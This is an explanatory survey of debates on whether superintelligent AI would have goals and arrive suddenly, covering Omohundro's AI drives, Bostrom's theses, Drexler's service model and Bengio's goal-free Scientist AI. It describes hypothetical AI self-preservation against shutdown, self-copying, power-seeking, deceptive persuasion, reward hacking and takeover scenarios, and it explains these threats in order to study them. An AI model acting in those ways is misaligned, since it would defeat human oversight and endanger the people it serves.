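# Whether superintelligent AI must have goals, and whether it would arrive suddenly or gradually

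## The worst case and the assumptions behind it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans, or large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI companies disagree about whether it would threaten humanity. Much of the disagreement comes from different views on whether such a system would have goals of its own and whether it would arrive suddenly. In the best-known account of an AI catastrophe, a machine with goals that nobody intended becomes far more capable than people within days or months and takes control from them. Critics reply that very capable AI could work without goals, as a tool or a set of services, and that it could improve gradually over years.

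### Superintelligence, agents, goals and takeoff

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, falls short because it excels in only one domain.

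That is a standard of performance, and it leaves open whether the system is trying to achieve anything.

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold, whether the cause is an open window or a January night. Its behaviour is goal-directed in a thin sense, since it makes one outcome more likely across varied circumstances, but it only reacts to a temperature reading and has no model of the world. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the contrasting example of a traveller who wants to be in New York, and so buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. The traveller chooses these actions to bring about an outcome, and relies on some picture of how airports and clocks work to do so. A system that chooses actions in this way, guided by a model of the world, is an agent.

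A chess program falls in between. It has a model, though only of the board, and it picks the moves that make a win more likely whatever the opponent does. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use chess programs to make the point that a machine need not be conscious to act on its preferences.

A route planner also uses a model to search through possibilities, but it stops before acting. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, emphasised this difference in a 2012 essay that the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 16* quotes at length. Google Maps scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky calls such a system a tool. He describes both tools and agents as calculating which action would maximise some quantity, so the two could be equally clever. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas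 an agent carries out the action.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible systems into four types. *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly for long-range objectives. A tool, in Bostrom's sense, is a system that its makers did not design to pursue goals. The types can overlap, since an oracle could be a tool without goals or an agent whose only permitted action is to answer.

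Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A sudden takeoff takes days to months, and a gradual one takes years or decades. In a gradual takeoff, people could watch early systems fail and correct the later ones, but a sudden takeoff would leave very little time for that.

### How the worst case came together

The argument that superintelligence would arrive suddenly is the oldest part of the worst case. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute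 (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, dates the idea to 1965 and quotes Good's explanation. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, though Gizmodo includes it. Good was hopeful on the whole, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. His reasoning does not require the machine to have goals of its own.

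The computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced goals into the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, is a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can play no more games once someone switches it off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen, and a sufficiently powerful robot would act to prevent it. More computers would help it play better, so it would also try to break into other machines and copy itself. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro stresses that the robot's self-protection follows from its goal and was not put there by a programmer. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

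Omohundro claims this for sufficiently advanced systems of any design, but his argument covers only agents. At the start of the talk, he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. A route planner doesn't meet that definition, however good its routes are.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) also objects to the robot itself, arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers gave it, namely positions and legal moves. More computing power would let the program search that space better, but it would not lead the program to consider guarding its power supply, because that is not a chess move. This seems right about ordinary chess programs. It is weaker against a system that can send messages or run code, and whose objective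 refers to events in the world. Omohundro stipulates that his robot is of this second kind, so the disagreement is partly about which systems people will build.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned these ideas into two theses about agents. According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end. For example, a superintelligence could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on one beach. This is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be very hard in practice.

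The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense. But they think a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes reflecting on one's own goals, and that such a machine would not keep a senseless goal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophe, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reply that plenty of people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

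Instrumental convergence is the other thesis. Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because those means help with almost anything. Bostrom lists five:

- Self-preservation, since an agent that still exists tomorrow can go on working towards its goal.
- Keeping its present final goals, since an agent that acquires different ones will stop working for the old ones.
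- Better reasoning and more knowledge.
- Better technology.
- More resources, such as matter, energy and computing power.

Even an agent with a modest goal might keep using resources after achieving it. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises its chance of success and has no other goal would keep checking.

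Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have no drive to file a tax return but file one anyway, because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

He also hedges the thesis. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent among rivals of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile. Bales and colleagues collect objections from writers who go further. Peter Salib doubts that AI systems would seek to improve themselves, because an unimproved system might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. J. Dmitri Gallow finds some of the supposed means plausibly convergent and others not. Ben Goertzel's objection is probably the strongest. He argues that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have, which human intentions and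 training methods will constrain, so a thesis about a wide range of possible goals may be of little help in predicting the few that developers instill.

### From "very capable" to "takes control"

In the worst case, a company builds a system that matches its own best researchers at designing AI. The system designs a better successor, that one designs another, and within weeks the latest version is far ahead of every person and every competing machine. The speed matters because it could leave no rival able to stop the system. Bostrom makes his strongest claims about an agent positioned to become the first superintelligence, which might gain a decisive advantage and shape the future according to its own preferences.

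The worst case also assumes that something has gone wrong with the AI's goals. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can happen in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by adjusting it according to a reward signal. First, the designers may reward the wrong thing. In one boat-racing video game, they rewarded points, and the system steered the boat in circles to collect them instead of winning the race. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. One system that learned to gather shields as protection against monsters kept gathering them where there were no monsters. Such errors are easy to see in a game, but a far more capable system might appear safe during development and become dangerous only after release. A company racing against competitors might release it without checking it carefully.

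The misaligned system, one with goals its developers or users did not intend, would then have reason to gain power and keep it. Bales and colleagues mention persuasion campaigns, new military technology and stock market profits as possible means. Being easy to copy might matter as much as intelligence, because many cooperating copies could be powerful even if no single one were extraordinary. People might also hand over control willingly, for instance when an army lets software direct its drones.

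At some point the system's interests conflict with human interests, because people could switch it off and they depend on resources it could use. This doesn't require the system to hate anyone. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, attributed the danger to competition for scarce resources and dismissed robot resentment as science fiction. Bostrom's example is a machine that calculates the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that yields more digits, then turn on them once it expects destroying them to yield more. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it.

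### Two assumptions that can come apart

The story assumes that the system is an agent with goals, and that it arrives suddenly. Each assumption can be true without the other.

Carlsmith's own argument relies on goal-directed agents but not on a sudden takeoff, which he says outright he does not regard as essential to the worry. He breaks the danger into six conditions and assigns them probabilities. None requires a rapid takeoff or a single dominant machine. Many agents, built by many companies over decades, could each take a little power until people had collectively lost it.

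Eric Drexler, an engineer who argues that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, describes the reverse case, a jump in capability without an agent. In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, he argues that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion is automating AI research and development, which does not rely on general-purpose agents. One system might propose designs, another test them and a third write the code, each stopping once its task was done. Progress could become extremely fast even though nothing in the process was pursuing a goal of its own.

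Although the two assumptions are logically independent, a sudden arrival makes a misaligned agent more dangerous. An agent that arrives gradually faces rivals, regulators and people who have seen earlier systems misbehave, all of whom may be absent if it arrives in a week. A sudden arrival does not, however, make the system more likely to be an agent.

### Must, will, and would be dangerous

Three claims about goals often run together in this debate, and they need different kinds of evidence.

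Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, claimed that a superintelligence must have goals. In an early reply to people who proposed oracles, he wrote that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. *Superintelligence 15* reproduces the passage. Because the claim is about necessity, one coherent design for a superintelligence without goals would refute it, even if nobody ever built it.

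The claim that superintelligence probably *will* have goals, because people will build it that way, is a forecast about engineering and business. Carlsmith defends such a forecast, arguing that agents will be useful enough to create strong incentives for building them, and that goal pursuit might also emerge as a by-product of training for complex tasks. A design for a goal-free superintelligence would not refute the forecast if developers had good commercial reasons not to use that design.

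Bostrom's two theses support only one of the three claims, the conditional one that superintelligence *would be dangerous* if it had goals. Both theses are about agents, and neither gives a reason to expect that a superintelligence will be one. Bales and colleagues single out the existence of goals as an assumption that deserves more scrutiny. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats "will be agentic" and "will be power-seeking" as separate premises, and adds that both properties come in degrees. A system could therefore be agent-like enough to run a company's accounts and still have little reason to seek power.

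The conditional could also be true in a world where no superintelligence ever has goals, but that world would not necessarily be safe. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an oracle that works exactly as its makers intended can still answer questions from someone who means harm.

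## The case for superintelligence as a collection of services

Holden Karnofsky and Eric Drexler each described a design for a superintelligence without goals, which would be impossible if a superintelligence had to have them. Karnofsky's 2012 design is a single program that works out the best course of action and shows it to a person. Drexler's 2019 design is a large collection of programs that each do one limited job, including building new programs. It is much more detailed and meets some of the objections raised against Karnofsky's.

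### A program that displays its answer

Karnofsky made his case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, traces the idea to Karnofsky's 2011 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn. Gwern thinks agents would outcompete tools.

According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent can make the same calculation from a fixed set of data and differ only in the instruction that follows. An agent carries out the best action, while a tool reports what that action is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the instruction can choose which kind of program to write. Watson, the question-answering program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent on television,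 but it can just as easily list its top answers with a score for each.

The tool isn't instructed to get its recommendation carried out, so Karnofsky sees no reason to expect it to trick its user. He contrasts it with the oracles that the Singularity Institute had discussed, which he took to be mostly agents locked in a box. A tool doesn't need a box, and a user who dislikes its recommendation can change a setting and ask again.

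Karnofsky also answered the objections he had heard most often. He argued that self-improvement does not require an agent, because people could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. A tool that lacked data could list what it needed and let its users decide whether to collect it. Some programmers might still build agents to get ahead of rivals, and he thought the right response was security measures to stop them. His argument rested on the premise that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions as steps separate from executing them, which he described as an intuition he was not highly confident in.

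### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year. He accepted that a planning program with no power to act might be the best design, but he denied that it would be simple to build or safe by default.

Yudkowsky replies in part that a route planner can use a standard search method because roads form a known network, but harder problems have no ready-made method. His example is the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new software. A planner that outperformed them on such problems would also have to do original research and write its own code, which would make it much less like a route planner.

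The display step worried him too. A chess program can recommend moving a pawn, but the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If the planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people cannot check by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted.

The designers might therefore require plans that people can understand, but the program then has to choose its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program, which scores its answers by their accuracy, replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true at no cost. If the program instead scores answers by how well things turn out for the patient, a false answer may score higher than a true one.

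In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky answered that programmers routinely build readable interfaces for software that works nothing like a human mind. Yudkowsky said that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and would be far harder to explain than a map. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of finding out why it made its recommendations, though he had not checked.

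Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could easily give a program a grasp of what its user wants. That worry has faded somewhat, since by 2023 Drexler could point to language models as usable, if imperfect, models of human approval. But the worry about explanations has grown. Karnofsky imagined a programmer writing the calculation and the display as separate pieces of code, whereas a neural network acquires its behaviour through training, and nobody writes its inner steps. An operator can still decide whether the output goes to a screen or to a machine, but finding a good answer and making it sound good may be parts of the same process inside the network. If developers also train the network on people's ratings of its answers, a persuasive answer can be rated higher than a correct one.

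*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a partial remedy by proposing that developers score advice by what would happen if the client followed it. Suppose an advisory program can recommend plan X, worth 100 to the client, or plan Y, worth 50, and the client has a 40% chance of following X and a 90% chance of following Y. If developers score the program by expected results, which are value times the chance of acceptance, Y wins by 45 to 40. The program could raise its score further by exaggerating to make the client more likely to accept. If developers instead assume that the client follows the advice, X wins by 100 to 50, and exaggerating doesn't raise the score.

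The remedy works only if developers use it. Drexler expects competition to push many of them to offer whichever adviser customers find most appealing instead.

### From one tool to many services

Drexler starts from what AI developers do. To automate document translation, for example, they define the task, collect examples, train a system, test it and release it, then use its mistakes to train a better version. Work that used to need a human translator becomes a service that people and other programs can use. Drexler calls the end point of this process comprehensive AI services, a collection of services wide enough to cover essentially any task at a superintelligent level.

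Each service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, though its knowledge can be as broad as the task requires. A superb translator would need to know about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but its job would still be only to turn one text into another. Bostrom's paperclip maker kept checking its 32 paperclips because nothing limited the time or resources it could use. A translation service has limits on both, and acquiring more computers or guarding against shutdown would use them up without improving the translation.

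Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to support his own argument. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, then a superintelligent system can have a goal as limited as translating a page by noon. He also expects strong optimisation to help, because developers who want a fast, cheap service will remove any computation that doesn't serve the task.

That last step holds only if training produces the limits the developers intended. The game-playing system that kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone shows that a trained system can learn a somewhat different goal from the one intended. Budgets and deadlines that developers impose from outside would still hold, at least as long as the system could not get around them.

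Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence, which people tend to confuse because humans learn as they work. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. With software the separation is routine. A released version can stay unchanged while a separate process gathers experience from thousands of copies and trains the next version, so the technology can improve without any system rewriting itself.

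His argument about AI research follows from this. Advances in AI will let people automate human tasks bit by bit, including the tasks people still do in AI research. His examples from 2017 include programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define where to search. As services take over more of the work, people move from writing code to saying what they want and judging the results. Each advance speeds up the next, but the improvement is spread across the whole research process, with no single system improving itself.

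Drexler thinks human supervision would mostly not slow AI development. A better training algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody builds an application with it, so basic research could run very fast while people set its aims and watched for trouble from outside. Applications need closer human guidance, but their developers have to find out what customers want anyway.

In this picture, general intelligence is a property of the whole collection. When a client asks for something that no existing service can do, the development services build one that can. Similarly, an economy can produce almost anything, although no single firm can.

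The development services can also supply agents as products. A client who wants a self-driving car, for example, could get a stable agent that drives and does nothing else. Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. The same services could supply a dangerous agent, and he thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. But he expects the world to have superintelligent help with security before then, and he doubts that anyone would need dangerous agents to do useful work.

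Drexler grants that the collection as a whole would tend towards the goals Bostrom lists. Useful software stays in use, successful services attract resources, and competition improves technology. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a word used for a plant's growth towards light, and denies that together they amount to a will.

### A drug, stage by stage

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once described a superintelligence with the task of curing cancer. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Drexler replies that it is hard to see why developers would treat "cure cancer" as one task at all. Medical research already consists of many different jobs, and different services could do them. If we combine his outline of medical research with his more detailed scheme for engineering design, the search for a new cancer drug might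 go like this:

1. A conversational service questions the research team and drafts a description of what they want, including the type of tumour, the side effects patients could tolerate and the acceptable cost. The team corrects the draft.
2. Another service turns the description into measurable requirements, and the team approves them.
3. A design service proposes molecules, simulates their effects and scores them against the requirements. It repeats this until its computing budget runs out, and saves useful partial designs in a shared library.
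4. Separately built services look for toxic effects and for errors in the simulations.
5. The team sees several candidates with different balances of benefit, risk and cost, and picks some to pursue.
6. Laboratory services run the experiments that the team has chosen. Ethics boards and regulators decide whether trials in patients may begin.
7. Monitoring services collect the results, and developers use them to improve the services at every earlier stage.

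The services could have superhuman skill at every stage, but only the people using them have the goal of curing cancer. Seizing a hospital's computers would not help the design service with its task, which ends when its budget runs out. People are needed both to keep the process in check and to decide how much nausea is worth an extra month of life, because a program cannot settle that on its own.

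Drugs are a favourable example because researchers can test a molecule on cells, then on animals, then on a few volunteers, so they don't have to trust the design service's predictions. This answers Yudkowsky's protein example fairly well. Staged testing would work less well for redesigning a national power grid. Engineers could test the plan in simulation and perhaps in one region, but some failures might appear only once the whole network was running on the new design. The people choosing between plans would then depend heavily on the services that criticise those plans.

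### Would one agent do better?

A chain of services loses information at each handover. A single agent that had talked to the patients, designed the molecule and watched the experiment fail might notice a connection that seven separate services would miss. It also wouldn't have to wait for a committee. If agents found better drugs sooner, companies that kept using separate services would fall behind.

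Drexler answers that the agent would also have to interpret the request, generate designs and test them, and that putting these steps inside one system hides them without making them easier. Developers would also lose the ability to test each part, replace a bad one or have one service check another. The handovers can be smooth, since services can share information and present the client with a single interface. Most of the fast steps don't have to wait for human approval. He accepts that speed will favour handing control to machines in some settings, such as missile defence and high-frequency trading.

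Drexler's argument is a strong reply to the claim that a superintelligence *must* have goals, even if an agent could do the same work somewhat better. It is weaker as a forecast of what people will build, because they may choose agents for even a modest advantage. His point about hidden complexity shows that an agent would have no shortcut around that complexity. But separate parts may still work less well than parts that learn together, because learning one task may improve performance on another.

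In 2023, Drexler conceded that large language models show how a single system can have a broad range of abilities, which undercuts his argument from complexity "significantly (but not decisively)". He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable, or safer, than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents, but he thought people would probably develop such unitary agents anyway.

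### One general model behind many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. It does not discuss foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A 2023 critique called this omission the report's main failing. The critic had the impression from the report that developers would train a new model for every task, starting with the cheapest, so automation would spread gradually across the economy. The critic allowed that Drexler may not have intended this.

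The critique uses an invented example to show what is wrong with that picture. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks then cost $10 trillion, and companies would automate them one at a time. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but the second costs only $1 billion, and all ten together cost $1.009 trillion. Companies would quickly go from automating almost nothing to automating a great deal. The cost of the general model would also limit the market to a few developers, and most services would be adapted from the same handful of models.

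The revised picture still includes specialised models, but for a different reason. A large model is expensive to run, so a company that only needs translation will want a smaller one that does little else. The critique is mostly an argument for updating Drexler's model, and it doesn't settle whether the core of that model was wrong.

This criticism also slightly oversimplifies the report. Drexler left open how tightly developers would integrate the components, and his translation example already applied very broad knowledge to a narrow task. But he admitted in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models were quite unlike anything he had anticipated. He concluded that general abilities can support focused roles. Developers adapt a general model to a job with further training and instructions, and it then does the job better and more cheaply.

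Drexler was largely right about how people use AI. The same model can translate a letter for one person and summarise a contract for another, and each job ends when the answer arrives. By 2023 developers were also using language models to generate training data and to give feedback on other models' answers, the kind of piecemeal automation of AI research he had described. He was particularly reassured that these models had learned so much about the world from text, with little or no practice at acting in it. That is less reassuring now that developers have added more training by trial and error on long tasks.

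Drexler wrongly expected generality to lie in a collection of services rather than in any single system, and this mistake affects his forecast about agents. In 2019 he could argue that a general agent would be harder to build than the collection, because someone would have to combine all the services in one system. Foundation models have since done much of that. Turning one into an agent takes comparatively little extra work, mainly giving it a goal, access to some tools, and a program that keeps prompting it for the next step. Companies now sell such agents. Drexler expected superintelligent services to come first and help contain the agents that followed, but that order looks much less certain if the same model can be used as either a service or an agent.

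Language models also complicate the idea of a system without goals. Drexler wrote in 2023 that they show intelligence emerging without goals, but that the right prompt can make them play the part of a system that has goals, including one that plans to conquer the world. Such a model could act out that plan without the reasoning about resources and self-preservation that Bostrom describes, and Drexler called the implications "far from reassuring".

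Common ancestry also causes problems within the chain. The drug example relies on separately built services to catch the design service's mistakes. If the design service and the critic come from the same foundation model, and that model is wrong about how the liver breaks down a compound, the critic may well approve the faulty molecule. Drexler points out that developers can make copies of a model differ through further training and different instructions. This would probably change what each copy emphasizes, but it is less likely to correct an error they all share. The research team would need laboratory tests or a model with a different ancestry to correct that.

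## The case for a predictor that has no goals

Drexler's services do narrow tasks, but the language models behind them learned from human writing, and people write with aims in mind. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to keep goals out earlier, during training. His proposed system, Scientist AI, would understand the world in depth but only estimate how probable statements are. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025, is trying to build it.

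### Intelligence without a preferred outcome

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A kitchen scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Each is a matter of degree, and *The Scientist AI* argues that removing any one greatly reduces the danger. Without affordances, an intelligent system can't act on its preferences, however strong they are. If it has many affordances but no preferences, it has no reason to use them in any particular direction.

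LawZero wants to keep the intelligence but restrict goal-directedness and influence. It relies mainly on restricting goal-directedness, because a useful predictor always has some influence. For example, a central bank may cut interest rates after reading a forecast of recession.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a world model joined to an inference machine. The world model generates theories that would explain the data, and the inference machine uses them to answer questions. Suppose fish are dying in a lake, and the evidence makes it 70% likely that a factory is poisoning the water and 30% likely that algae are using up the oxygen. Someone asks whether the fish would recover if the factory closed. If recovery is 90% likely under the poisoning theory and 20% likely under the algae theory, the machine returns 0.7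 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, regardless of what anyone wants to happen to the factory.

Such an average, which statisticians call Bayesian, weights each theory by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the evidence. The data and the starting assumptions determine a single value for the average, so training has one correct answer to aim at. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect more computing power to make the system both more accurate and safer. They contrast this with experiments in which present systems became more prone to deception with more training. They hope scientists will use the system directly, for ordinary research and for designing smarter AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates how much harm an AI agent's proposed action would do.

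### Separating claims from facts

The 2025 paper contains no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplies the mathematics and a list of requirements for training. The paper addresses implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may not be able to detect in a system's outputs. It traces this behaviour to two sources. The first is that a model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. The second is that developers often train the model further on people's ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the reader.

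To avoid imitation, software would first sort every record in the data into one of two forms. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Such a record can be true even if what was said is false, like a flat-Earth website's claim, or neither true nor false, like "Hello!"

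The trained model, called the Predictor, could still learn only to forecast what people say. To prevent this, whenever a source has claimed X, a second model called the Explainer must include "X is true" as a possible explanation, and the Predictor must give that statement a probability.

If ten thousand web pages praise a diet pill but three trials measure no weight loss, a model that has learned to continue web pages will probably praise the pill. The Predictor also has to account for the measurements, and "the pill does nothing and its makers pay for reviews" explains the praise and the measurements better than "the pill works". It should therefore give a low probability that the pill works and a high probability that the next web page will praise it, and it would learn more about the makers than about the pill from ten thousand more pages.

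This depends on the network learning the ordinary meaning of "X is true". In subjects with few direct measurements, such as the motives of politicians, the phrase might come to mean "respectable sources say X", which would often fit the data about as well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would fail to fit some translations, contradictions or measurements, and so would explain the data less simply. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. One test they suggest is to ask the Predictor about the same statement both as a fact and as a claim someone made, and compare the answers.

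### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can be accurate and still steer events toward what it forecast. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict how Brazil will do. The player could be right by predicting defeat and then playing badly. A predictor could do something similar if its forecasts influence events.

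Training must therefore be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the process may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers would cause. A company would break this rule if it released five versions to a few customers and kept the one whose forecasts most often came true, because a version that caused its own forecasts to come true would have an advantage. The company must instead choose the version that best fits a dataset fixed before release. Later events can enter the dataset for a future version as ordinary records.

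The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers, and training can correct it when its answers are wrong.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Let $P_0$ be the prior, the probabilities before any data come in. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible reshuffling of possible worlds that leaves both the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. It might swap heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin, for example. Write $Q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that predictor $Q$ gives to statement $y$ given $x$, and $\sigma y$ for what $y$ becomes after the reshuffling. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

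$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such reshuffling and every question it can answer. Training tries to lower a score $J$, which measures how far the predictor is from the ideal. That score is consequence-invariant if $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$, where $\sigma Q$ is the predictor after the same relabelling. The training process is consequence-invariant if each step from one predictor to the next is exactly as likely as the corresponding step between their relabelled versions. So where the past and the prior give no grounds for telling two futures apart, training cannot favour either of them. The authors require this of the score and the process, and accept that a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors by accident.

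They illustrate the condition with a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right at each turn. The published probability of a move to the right becomes the true probability, provided it lies between 25% and 75%. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right, and all its forecasts would be well calibrated. Swapping left and right turns −5 into +5, so an invariant predictor that announces 75% at −5 must announce 25% at +5. The steering predictor announces 75% at both, so it fails the condition.

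However, a predictor that steers the marker to 0 still passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. Protecting against a particular kind of steering requires finding a symmetry that exposes it. A number line has an obvious symmetry, but it is much harder to find a rearrangement of the real world that swaps a rise in one company's shares for an equally probable fall and keeps everything else consistent. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and leave it for later work.

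### A forecast that causes a bank run

A sound bank is the subject of a rumour, and a newspaper wants to publish the Predictor's forecast of a run. If the published probability is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. At 50% or above, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. A forecast of 30% would be wrong as soon as it appeared, because the true chance would then be 5%. Only 5% and 95% remain correct after publication. In symbols, a self-consistent forecast $q$ satisfies

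$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid \text{do}(\text{publish } q)),$$

where "do" marks an action taken in the world, as opposed to a piece of evidence about it.

Forecasts of a 5% and a 95% chance of a bank run would be equally accurate once published, so a predictor that preferred panic could choose 95% without being any less accurate. In Bengio and colleagues' design, ordinary program code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, makes the choice instead. The scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a run if the newspaper published 5%, 30%, 95% or no forecast at all. With no forecast, the probability might be 6%. The scaffold then finds the two forecasts that would be correct if published and chooses between them using a written rule that people can inspect. If the rule is to take the forecast with the lower risk of harm, the scaffold releases 5%.

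A guardrail also compares the effect of releasing each answer with the effect of withholding it. Publishing the 95% prediction would raise the odds of a run almost 300-fold, so the guardrail would block it. LawZero describes the same check for a question about whether a recipe would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

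Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. If drivers avoid a bridge whenever it is forecast to be busy, and crowd onto it otherwise, the scaffold can only release the forecast that comes closest to being self-consistent.

Fornasiere and colleagues mention another rule for choosing between self-consistent answers, which ignores consequences and picks the least committal answer about the future. If that means the answer nearest to 50%, the rule can't choose between 5% and 95%, which are equally far from it. If the town were more nervous and the self-consistent answers were 5% and 80%, the rule would pick 80% and set off the run. Picking the less harmful answer works better here, but it gives the system as a whole a goal, although one that people chose and wrote down.

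In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested avoiding the problem by asking what would happen in a world where the Predictor did not exist. This method gives 6% for the bank, which is nearly right, but its answer for the bridge could be badly wrong because it describes a day when no driver has seen the forecast.

### What the theorem proves

Training passes through many imperfect predictors, and some might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a permitted amount compared with a system that never answers. They sort predictors into bands with similar scores on $J$ and prove that, at any step of training,

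$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

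The proof takes a few lines. The total probability is the sum, over all bands, of the chance that training lands in a band times the share of dangerous predictors in that band. Each share is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, and the chances of landing in the various bands add up to one, so the total is also at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The hard part is showing that these two quantities are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either of them directly in practice.

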